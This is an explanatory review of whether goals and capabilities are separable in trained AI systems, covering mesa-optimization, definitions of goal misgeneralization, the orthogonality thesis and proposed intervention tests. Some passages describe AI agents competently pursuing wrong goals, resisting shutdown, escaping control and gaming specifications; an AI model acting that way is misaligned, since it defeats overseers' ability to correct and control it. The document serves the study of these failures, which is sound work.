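# Goals and capabilities as separate parts of an AI system

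## Background: how AI systems are trained and why people divide them into goals and capabilities

Researchers often describe a trained AI system as a set of goals plus a set of capabilities. A goal is what the system's behavior aims at, and a capability is something it can bring about when its behavior aims at it. People describe each other this way too: a skilled locksmith can work for tenants or for burglars, and an honest friend can be bad at opening locks. The goal-capability split is the claim that a goal part and a capability part together produce a system's behavior, and that either can change while the other stays the same. Much of its importance comes from a failure called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something its developers did not intend. Researchers disagree about whether the split describes a real structure in trained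 systems or is only a convenient way to talk about their behavior.

### A maze with red doors

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which programs learn by trial and error from numerical scores. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe a small game in which an agent has to find its way through a maze to a door. At each step, the agent observes the state of the maze and makes a move. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose a move based on what it observes. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes the policy as a function π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. At one junction, a policy might assign a probability of 0.9 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right.

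The programmers also write a reward function, which scores what happens. Here it gives 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. During training the agent runs through many mazes while a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward that follows each step. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A short route to the door then gives a higher return than a long one.

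The reward function is part of the training set-up. Once training ends, the policy alone determines what the agent does, and the programmers could delete the reward function without changing the agent's behavior. So we can't tell whether the trained agent contains a separate goal just because someone wrote one separately in the code.

The training distribution is the range of mazes the agent meets in training and how often each one appears. Suppose that in these mazes every door is red and nothing else is. A reward for reaching a door and a reward for reaching something red then give the same score in every training maze. If the agent later meets mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, it faces a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it now meets. The agent might walk reliably to the blue door, or just as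 reliably to the red objects. Or, as Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote, it might fail to generalize at all, and perhaps blunder about in dead ends. It is natural to describe the agent that heads for red objects as one that kept its skill at mazes but had the wrong goal all along.

### Training a language model

The systems behind today's chatbots begin differently. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of their development, two of which matter most here. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network a huge amount of text and adjust its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If it is given half a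 recipe, for example, it produces a plausible second half.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the model for outputs that people prefer and penalize it for others. For mathematics and computer code, they can often use a program to check the model's answers and reward it for correct ones. The word "policy" also applies to language models, where it means the model's rule for producing the next piece of text given the text so far.

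Post-training can improve a model's capabilities as well as shape its goals, so the two training stages do not correspond neatly to the split between capabilities and goals. For example, rewarding a model for correct proofs is a way to make it better at proofs. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

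### Beliefs and desires, probabilities and utilities

The division between goals and capabilities is much older than machine learning. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, traces a version of it to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. For example, a thirsty person who believes there is water in the next room will go and get it, but someone with no use for water will stay where they are. A person who wanted to put out a fire could act on the same belief.

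Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, uses separate numbers for what an agent expects and what it wants. For each action a, the agent gives every possible outcome o a probability P(o | a) and a utility U(o), which measures how much the agent wants that outcome. The theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over outcomes of P(o | a) × U(o). Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 in any weather, and leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 7, so the agent carries it. If a new forecast cuts the chance of rain to 0.1, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 9, and the agent leaves it at home. The agent would also leave it if the chance of rain stayed at 0.3 but it minded getting wet less, so that the utility of being caught without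 an umbrella rose from 0 to 6. Leaving it would then have an expected utility of 8.8. The first change is in a probability and the second is in a utility, but a neighbor who sees only that the agent has no umbrella can't tell which one happened.

Reinforcement learning problems are divided in the same way. A programmer specifies how the world responds to actions and, separately, which results earn reward. In the maze, for example, the programmer could reward the agent for reaching coins instead of doors without moving any walls. Some agents also learn an internal counterpart of each part. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that plans with a learned transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then scores the predicted path with a learned reward model, p(rₜ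 | sₜ). An engineer can identify both models in such an agent's design. A policy can also be a single network that turns observations into actions, with no component labeled as either model. Whether such a network has anything that plays the role of a reward model depends on what it learned, which the mathematics of its training problem does not determine.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement of the division in AI safety is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and it could be as odd as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

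Bostrom considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that these beliefs would bring certain motives with them. Hume's view that no belief motivates by itself would answer this objection, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He points out that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motives its beliefs produce, or that high intelligence might not require the motivating beliefs at all. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and the thesis requires only that kind of intelligence.

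Some combinations of goals and capabilities may be impossible or may not last. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these as minor qualifications, which seems fair.

In Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals are two axes of a space of logically possible agents, and each agent is one point in that space. The thesis does not imply that an AI system has separate goal and intelligence modules, though people sometimes read it that way. Books can likewise vary independently in subject and language, but no book has some pages that hold its subject and others that hold its language. Bostrom allows that the thesis could be true even of a system so alien that nothing in it clearly functions as a belief or a desire. He adds in a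 note that the thesis does not imply that any chosen goal would be easy to install, even for someone who knows how to build the intelligence.

*General Purpose Intelligence*, a later paper defending a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, is also about which agents are possible. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, and that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Neither claim implies that any current network has a separate part for goals. Bostrom's thesis could still be true if goals and skills turned out to be inseparable in current networks.

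### From possible agents to trained networks

Hubinger and colleagues applied the division to what training produces. They first distinguish what a system is for from what, if anything, it pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They use the word "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally and can't be determined from its behavior alone.

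The learning algorithm that adjusts a network is an optimizer in this sense, and its criterion is the base objective. If the resulting network also searches, it is a second optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and its own objective is the mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly, because training selects for whatever scores well on the training distribution. In the red-door mazes, the base objective could be reaching a door while the mesa-objective is reaching something red. If the distribution then shifts, they write, such a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not."

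This gives the split a definite meaning, but only for systems that search. Optimizers have an explicit objective by definition, so the open question is whether training produces optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues did not think it always does, since simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. They expected that for many 2019 models, training did most of the optimizing and produced a network of finely tuned heuristics.

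They offer a toy model of when search would pay. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget P of optimization power, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. A network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of that budget to produce. What remains goes into tuning, which training has to spread over all N situations, whereas the network can direct its whole search at whichever situation it is in. The power available per situation is then

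(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Hubinger and colleagues model how training divides its optimization between building search into a network and directly tuning the network's behavior on each of N tasks. Let f(x) be the optimization needed to produce x bits of search. If each further bit takes more optimization to produce than the last, the total optimization applied to each task is greatest where f′(x) = N, so more search is worth building in when the environment is more varied. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifications, and it leaves open whether gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which networks learn, can reach a network that searches. They also assume that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, and concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

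A system's behavioral objective is the objective that an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. This is a weaker notion than a goal the system contains, because arguably everything has a behavioral objective. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Finding an objective that fits a system's behavior is therefore easy, and is poor evidence that the system contains a goal.

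*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short companion note that grew out of the same collaboration, introduced the picture with two explicit axes. Engineers usually treat robustness as one quantity: how far performance drops when conditions change. Mikulik proposed two, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". A system that breaks in a new situation and one that competently pursues the wrong objective may get the same low score, but he judged the second failure more dangerous, since a capable enough agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. For some systems, we might therefore prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

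Mikulik admitted that nobody had an obvious way to measure the two axes. One reader suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behavior after the shift, training a fresh system on that function, and counting the steps it needed to catch up. This works only if the inferred reward function is the right one. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, another reader asked why two dimensions should be better than one if a policy cannot be decomposed into a planner and a reward function. The reply was that people draw on more than raw behavior and can often tell incompetence from bad intent, and that researchers can probe a failure by prompting a model differently or training it a little further. Much of the later debate was already present in this exchange. Experiments followed in 2021. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey reported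 what they called the first explicit demonstrations of agents that kept their capabilities under a shift but pursued the wrong objective.

### Why it matters whether the split is real

Ngo and colleagues give the practical reason for distinguishing goals from capabilities. Their agent has a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Improving the transition model normally helps, because the agent predicts better and makes fewer mistakes. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement may do harm, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal. Engineers have to fix the reward model instead, which they can do because they know where it is in the system.

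Risk assessments use a similar separation. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for an AI system to escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Treating capability and propensity as two conditions makes sense whether or not a network stores them in different places. Saying that developers can measure or change each one separately is a stronger claim.

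Goals and capabilities may be separate parts of a trained system, or the two words may only sort its behavior after the fact. If they are separate, each should stay fixed or change without the other when researchers intervene on the system or conditions change. A developer could then improve a system's capabilities without undoing corrections to its goals, and correct its goals without undoing gains in capability. If they are not separate, training meant to change one may also change the other, and developers would have to check both after every change.

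## How goal misgeneralization is defined

An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it still walks reliably to red objects after the doors have turned blue. Ngo and colleagues contrast this failure with capability misgeneralization, in which a policy acts incompetently in a new situation. To use this distinction, a researcher has to decide what counts as competence and which goal the behavior advances. Researchers have proposed three detailed definitions of goal misgeneralization, which differ on these questions and sometimes on how to classify the same failure.

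### Agents and devices

Langosco, Koch and colleagues proposed a formal definition of goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The paper revises the 2021 work on objective robustness and adopts the new term, which the researcher Rohin Shah had suggested.

They compare two ways to explain a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run. One explanation treats the system as an agent that seeks reward under some reward function R. The other treats it as a device, a fixed policy d that turns observations into actions and seeks nothing. Nobody knows the right R or d in advance, so each explanation averages over all the candidates:

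A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) × η(R), summed over reward functions R

D(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) × η(d), summed over devices d

Here P(τ | R) is the probability that an agent seeking R would produce the trajectory, and P(τ | d) is the probability that device d would. The weights η(R) and η(d) are priors for how plausible each candidate is before anyone sees the system act. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there. Researchers can then rank the goals it might be pursuing by P(τ | R) × η(R).

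The priors can decide which explanation wins for the same behavior. Suppose a system crosses ten different squares of a grid, makes one of four possible moves on each, and ends in a corner. Suppose also that there are 100 equally plausible goals, and that an agent seeking the corner would take this exact route half the time. If the route is very unlikely under every other goal, A(τ) is about 0.5/100, or 0.005. If every way of assigning moves to squares is an equally plausible device, D(τ) is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million, and the agent explanation wins easily. But with a prior of 0.01 on the single device that makes exactly these moves, D(τ) would be at least 0.01, and the device explanation would win.

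If the devices include every possible policy, one of them is the policy under study. No model of a reward-seeker can predict that policy's behavior better, on average, than the policy's own probabilities do. The agent explanation can therefore do better than the device explanation only if the device prior gives that policy very little weight.

Langosco and colleagues admit that it is hard to define a useful prior over goals, and that the calculations quickly become intractable in large environments. They did the calculations for a 20-by-20 grid, using uniform priors and trajectories that they generated by simple rules. For a walker that took the shortest path to a fixed spot, even though the goal had moved elsewhere, the probability of being an agent was 0.9999. For one that moved at random unless it came across a memorized path, the probability was 0.07. Both results are correct, but the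 cases were easy, because a device in this test could observe only the type of cell in front of it, while an agent had access to its own position and the goal's. A device with so little information can hardly imitate a walker that takes the shortest path from any starting point.

### Capabilities as what tuning brings out

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues wanted a definition that would work for any learning system. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there faster than they could teach it from scratch. Tuning might mean writing a better prompt or training the model on a small amount of extra data. They call the model's behavior consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning.

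Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Langosco and colleagues do not require the model to be capable of pursuing the intended goal. Shah and colleagues added this requirement because they would call it a capability failure if the model lacked that ability.

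One example from Shah and colleagues used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind described in 2021. They gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues about expressions such as j + o − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and in each dialogue the computer asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user typed 6. Its arithmetic still worked, and they describe its unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. One could also say that it copied a pattern from the prompt, since all ten samples contained questions. Their definition allows both descriptions because it does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

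Under this definition, goals and capabilities are both tasks, and a goal is a task that the model does well with no tuning. A system therefore can't have a goal that it is bad at pursuing. For example, a beginner who tries hard to win at chess but loses every game does not have the goal of winning. Most people would say that the beginner has the goal but lacks the skill, and the distinction between goals and capabilities is supposed to describe such cases. Langosco and colleagues allow for such a beginner to some extent, because the agents in their calculation can make random errors.

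The boundary also depends on how much tuning counts as quick, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. They illustrate it with an assistant that books flights for a user named Alice. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. But in both training examples she chose a non-stop flight over flights with stops, and weights of 1, −5 and 2 predict her choices equally well. An assistant that learns the second set will book expensive night flights when it can. Shah and colleagues count a change of weights as quick tuning, so the assistant is still capable of choosing cheap flights. It is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no way to count them. Goals are easy to separate from capabilities in this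 example because the designer built the assistant with a distinct list of weights.

### Environments that fit more than one goal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define goal misgeneralization in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which studies whether developers can train an AI to report its beliefs honestly. They draw the environment as a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which. The variables include the agent's decision and the utility U, the objective that the developers use in training. A distribution shift changes how some of the variables behave. An agent is a rule that supplies a policy for every possible shift. It is robustly capable over a range of conditions if its policy earns the highest possible expected utility in each of them.

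A training environment is ambiguous between U and another utility function V if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training condition. Friedl and colleagues say that V substantially diverges from U if, in at least one condition, every policy that is optimal for V does very badly on U. An agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent is optimal for U in every training condition but, in new conditions, is optimal for some V and does very badly on U.

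For example, developers might train an agent to label computer code as correct or incorrect, using a human engineer's judgments. If the engineer judges every training example correctly, the goals "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" lead to the same answers in training, but to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if training could produce any agent that is optimal in the training conditions, and those conditions are ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, then training may produce an agent that pursues V outside them. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't establish how likely such an agent is. In practice, training favors some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to determine which goal a system learns, as do Shah and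 colleagues.

Requiring optimal behavior makes the definition precise, but few real agents would meet the requirement. The phrase "some V" also makes the definition too broad, because any agent is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 for exactly the moves it makes and 0 for all others. Even an incompetent agent would then count as competently pursuing the wrong goal. Avoiding this means restricting which functions can serve as V. Langosco and colleagues can give contrived goals a low prior, and Shah and colleagues ask for a non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible. Either way, someone has to judge which goals are reasonable before deciding whether a system is pursuing one.

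### Hard cases

In Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to that end. They suggest that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in its new position. That sounds like a failure of perception, and people usually count perception as a capability. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the moved coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible. The coin evidently had little effect on the agent's behavior, but this would be true whether the agent couldn't pick out the coin or didn't tend to pursue it.

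Langosco and colleagues' definition classifies the failure the same way under either explanation, because it uses only the reward and the trajectories. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the classification depends on what happens if someone trains the same agent a little further with coins in new places. If the agent soon collects them, it already had the capability and its goal was wrong. If it needs as much training as a new agent would, it lacked the capability. Goals and capabilities may also be hard to separate in principle, because what an agent can perceive limits what it can pursue. For example, an agent that can't tell a coin from the background can hardly have coins as its goal.

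Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where each key opens one chest and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In the test, where this ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues conclude that it had learned to collect keys. A false belief could explain much of this behavior, since an agent whose goal was only to open chests but that expected keys to run short would also gather every key it could.

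A corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of a run trying to reach those keys instead of opening the remaining chests. This supports the explanation in terms of goals, because the agent already had keys to use and so an expected shortage doesn't explain the behavior. But the agent also mistook the display for keys it could pick up, which is an error of perception. The behavior would not meet Friedl and colleagues' standard with key-collecting as V, because chasing keys that the agent can't reach is a poor way to collect keys.

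A wrong goal can also ruin performance. Narla and colleagues found that their skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues interpret the classifier as having the goal of detecting rulers. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, points out that such a system will also fail to predict malignancy on more varied photographs, so a goal failure and a capability failure occur together. Whether we call the classifier competent depends on whether we score it on finding tumors or rulers, and it may not be good at finding rulers either, since they could influence its predictions without it detecting them reliably. Hadshar adds that developers are unlikely to deploy systems whose wrong goals visibly damage their performance.

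Other failures may come from faulty feedback, and researchers call these specification gaming. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences and that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. The model might have learned to give informative answers to harmless questions, then answered harmful ones the same way. But OpenAI had told the people who compared answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred harmful answers. Shah and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations.

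### Which generalizes further

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. By alignment he means roughly the match between what a system pursues and what its developers want. Many different training tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as many different sums depend on the same laws of arithmetic. A system that misjudges distances will miss coins, keys and doors, so it has reason to correct its estimates whatever its goal is. A system that takes a perfect route to the wrong place has no such reason to correct its goal, because it has succeeded by its own standard. Soares therefore argues that training tends toward good capabilities but leaves the goal as "a free parameter". He sees no comparable pull toward the goals that developers prefer.

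Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left many descendants, and in doing so produced hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not make it their overriding goal, and they invented condoms. Soares observes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about offspring. He expects that when an AI's general ability suddenly increases, trained habits such as letting operators shut it down will similarly fail to generalize.

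Training corrects a wrong goal if the goal reduces reward. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for goals that produce the same behavior as the intended goal throughout training and different behavior only later, as in Friedl and colleagues' ambiguous environments. One commenter on his post also doubts the comparison with evolution, because evolution selected policies directly, whereas developers of some AI systems can train a model of the world and a reward function separately. The commenter expects alignment to generalize better as a result, though not well enough to solve the problem. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a forum post, supports Soares's position and argues that training favors simple solutions, which helps intelligent behavior carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behavior.

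The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that alignment may generalize further than capabilities. People often write about their values, so a model that learns from human text learns a great deal about them. Judging an outcome is also usually easier than achieving it. For example, far more diners can judge a soufflé than make one. A model might therefore recognize good outcomes in situations where it doesn't know how to achieve them.

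However, recognizing what people value is itself a capability. Language models answer moral questions well, but this does not reassure Soares, because he doubts whether they will act on the answers. Millidge's point still has some merit, since it is probably easier to train a model to pursue something it already represents well. The question is hard to settle in advance, and Soares concedes that most of the early evidence he expected has already appeared without persuading skeptics.

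*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous an AI will be and how closely people will supervise it. People who keep checking an AI's work can correct its goals as well as its beliefs. When an AI learns by itself from the results of its actions, its goals get much less correction.

Millidge's claim also requires a different definition of a goal from the one Shah and colleagues use. Under their definition, a system that pursues the intended goal in a new setting does the task well there, so alignment can never extend further than capability. Millidge can be right only if a system can aim at the right outcome and fail to achieve it.

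## What would make the division more than a convenient description

Both Langosco et al. and Shah et al. can say that an agent has the wrong goal without showing that it contains a goal as a separate part. People who talk about an agent's goals and capabilities may therefore be making different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

### Three claims

For a video game agent that jumps over obstacles and collects coins, the weakest claim is that "it wants coins and is good at jumping" fits what the agent does. This as-if description might summarize thousands of runs well even if nothing in the agent corresponds to wanting coins or to skill at jumping.

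A stronger claim is that a developer could also change the agent's goal without changing its skill, and vice versa. For example, the agent might jump as well as before after being retrained to collect gems, or still head for coins after its jumping was impaired. The division would then be an invariant structure, meaning that its parts stay fixed, or change one at a time, under a stated class of interventions.

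The strongest claim is that the agent stores its goal in one place and its skills in another. The planning agent that Ngo and colleagues describe does this, because it has a learned reward model and a separate learned transition model. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store goal information.

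The division between goals and capabilities could be real even if the two are not located in separate parts of the network. In a toy neural network, for example, the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂, might set how strongly the agent prefers coins to gems, while the difference, w₁ − w₂, sets how well it jumps. Adding 1 to both weights raises the sum by 2 without changing the difference, and adding 1 to w₁ while subtracting 1 from w₂ raises the difference by 2 without changing the sum. A developer could therefore change the goal or the skill separately, although each weight contributes to both. A researcher who could only delete one weight at a time would change both at once, and might conclude that they were inseparable.

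### Inflation and unemployment

Economists argued about a similar problem in the 1970s. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation called the Phillips curve. The large forecasting models of the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that this did not follow, however well the models fitted the data.

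Lucas offered a simple model of why the relation appears. A seller sees the price of her own goods but not the general price level. If her price rises, customers may want more of what she sells, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may be rising, which is not. She can't tell which, so she treats an unexpected rise as partly good news and produces somewhat more. In simplified form,

output = normal output + θβ × (inflation − expected inflation).

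Here β measures how readily sellers shift production from one period to another, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to their own market.

Suppose that θβ is 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, firms need more workers, and unemployment falls. An economist who plots many such years will find what looks like a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Now suppose the government aims for 4% every year. Once people expect 4%, the term in brackets is zero, so output and unemployment return to normal while inflation stays at 4%.

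The slope of the relation can also change. In Lucas's model, θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, θ is 1/2. If an erratic policy then triples σ², θ falls to 1/4 and the same surprise has half the effect.

This argument is now known as the Lucas critique. Lucas did not dispute that the models made good short-term forecasts, but he argued that good forecasts under one policy are no evidence about what will happen under another, because people adapt to the new policy. He still expected β to stay fairly stable, since it depends on things like how well goods keep in storage. He proposed that economists treat the parameters of people's behavior as functions of the policy, and estimate those functions.

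A description of an AI agent as goals plus capabilities could fail in the same way. It might predict the agent's behavior very well until a developer retrains the agent, and then predict it badly. The cause would usually be different, because people adapt when they notice a new policy, whereas retraining adjusts weights that may serve both a goal and a skill. But in both cases, a good fit before the change does not show that the description will hold afterward.

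Invariance always holds relative to a class of interventions. For example, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that estimates from past data can remain valid for policy changes so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers agents that perform nearly optimally under a set of changes to their environment. These changes include hiding some of the agent's inputs but exclude changes to its utility or its decision. Good performance under them would therefore be no evidence of what happens when a developer retrains the goal.

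### When a pattern is real

Some philosophers would say that a good description is never merely convenient. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a pattern in data is really there. He imagines sending someone a picture made of 900 black and white dots. The sender can always list every dot, using 900 bits. But if the picture consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. With nine stray dots, the list of exceptions takes about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to pick out one dot in 900. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list of dots, even if nobody has found that description.

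Dennett applies his idea of real patterns to beliefs and desires. Someone could in principle build a chess computer out of cells on a huge grid that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the state of trillions of cells, or by asking what a good chess player would do. The second method takes far less computation and usually works, so Dennett would say that it picks out a real pattern.

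Dennett does not think the pattern has to match a process inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains corresponding structures. Dennett replies that a system can follow a rule of thought without representing it, much as a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. If Dennett is right, the goal-capability split could be real in a network that has no separate goal module.

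However, Dennett's criterion is too weak for some purposes. The Phillips curve was a real pattern in his sense, since one line summarized many years of data, but it misled people who used it to choose a policy. Dennett's partial answer is that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has also found a causal power, which experimenters can test by varying things. For example, a sign that offers a free lunch draws a crowd, and changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its color. This seems right for patterns that have survived such experiments. A developer who wants to retrain an agent still has to run the experiments, because a pattern's success at compressing past behavior doesn't show whether it will survive them.

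Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more skeptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In one example, a mouse moves around a grid where every route ends in a black hole. Wandering at random gets the mouse there as reliably as the best plan would, so whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeler sets up the problem. They also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse's goal is a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger.

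These difficulties are real, and researchers have to choose a model before they can test it, but their choice doesn't determine the result. If a model implies that retraining an agent's goal will leave its ability to jump intact, and the agent can no longer jump, the model was wrong.

### Behavior and what lies inside

Researchers in AI safety have also disagreed about whether goals are a matter of behavior or of internal structure. Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness is behavioral, so two systems that would behave identically in every possible environment are equally goal-directed, even if one is only a giant table of responses. People want to know whether a system is goal-directed because this helps them predict whether it will be safe and useful, and both depend on what it does.

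Richard Ngo objected that some concepts make more sense in terms of what happens inside a system. For example, a person can be angry and do nothing, or can pretend to be angry, and a definition of anger based on behavior would struggle with both cases. He also doubted that two generally intelligent systems could behave identically everywhere unless they were thinking in much the same way, since a finite system can't store a response to everything. Ngo compared the Go program AlphaGo, which searches through possible continuations of a game, with one of its networks, which plays well without any search. It would be hard to tell the two apart by watching them play, but knowing which one searches helps to predict what they will do in unfamiliar positions.

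The practical disagreement is smaller than it seems. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi still wants to define goal-directedness by a range of behaviors, but he rejects the idea that only behavior helps to detect it. He thinks researchers will probably need to know about a system's structure to find out what it would do.

Shimi's definition also covers every environment a system might meet but not every change someone might make to the system, which matters for the goal-capability split. Two agents could collect coins identically in every possible level of a game. If both were then retrained in the same way to collect gems, one might jump as well as before while the other had forgotten how. Under Shimi's definition, the original agents would be equally goal-directed, but developers could change the goal separately from the capability in only one of them. The agents' behavior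 would reveal this difference only after someone retrained them. Formal proofs show that, without an intervention, the same behavior fits many combinations of goal and competence.

### Changing the parts, separately and together

The most direct test is to change one part and see whether the other survives. A researcher could retrain an agent's goal and check whether it still jumps as well, then impair its jumping and check whether it still has the same goal. To measure the goal separately, she could record which object the agent approaches on flat ground. To measure the skill separately, she could give the agent only one object to approach and count how often it clears the obstacles in the way. Testing in both directions, as researchers who study brain damage try to do, is better because a skill might survive retraining simply by being hard to disrupt.

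A harder test is to predict the effect of two changes together from the effect of each alone. The following numbers are invented. An agent heads for the coin in 30% of runs and for a gem in the rest. Whichever it chooses, it clears the obstacles 80% of the time, and it collects the coin only if it both heads for it and clears the obstacles. It therefore collects the coin in 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, of runs. Retraining its goal raises the share of runs in which it aims at the coin to 90%. Separately, in a copy of the original agent, a handicap cuts obstacle clearing from 80% to 40%. If goal and capability are independent parts, the results should be:

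| Coins collected | Normal jumping | Handicapped jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Before goal retraining | 24% | 12% |
| After goal retraining | 72% | 36% |

The researcher measures the first three numbers and predicts the fourth, 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, before she makes both changes to one agent. If the agent then collected the coin in only 10% of runs, this would count against the split. Chance would be unlikely to explain the gap even with 100 runs, because the result would typically fall within about five percentage points of a correct prediction.

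The 10% could arise because the handicap disturbed the new goal, so that the agent aimed at the coin only 25% of the time. It could also arise because the retrained agent relied more on whatever the handicap damaged, so that it cleared only about 11% of obstacles. The researcher should therefore measure aiming and clearing again after both changes, even if the total is 36%, because an agent that aimed at the coin 60% of the time and cleared 60% of obstacles would give the same total.

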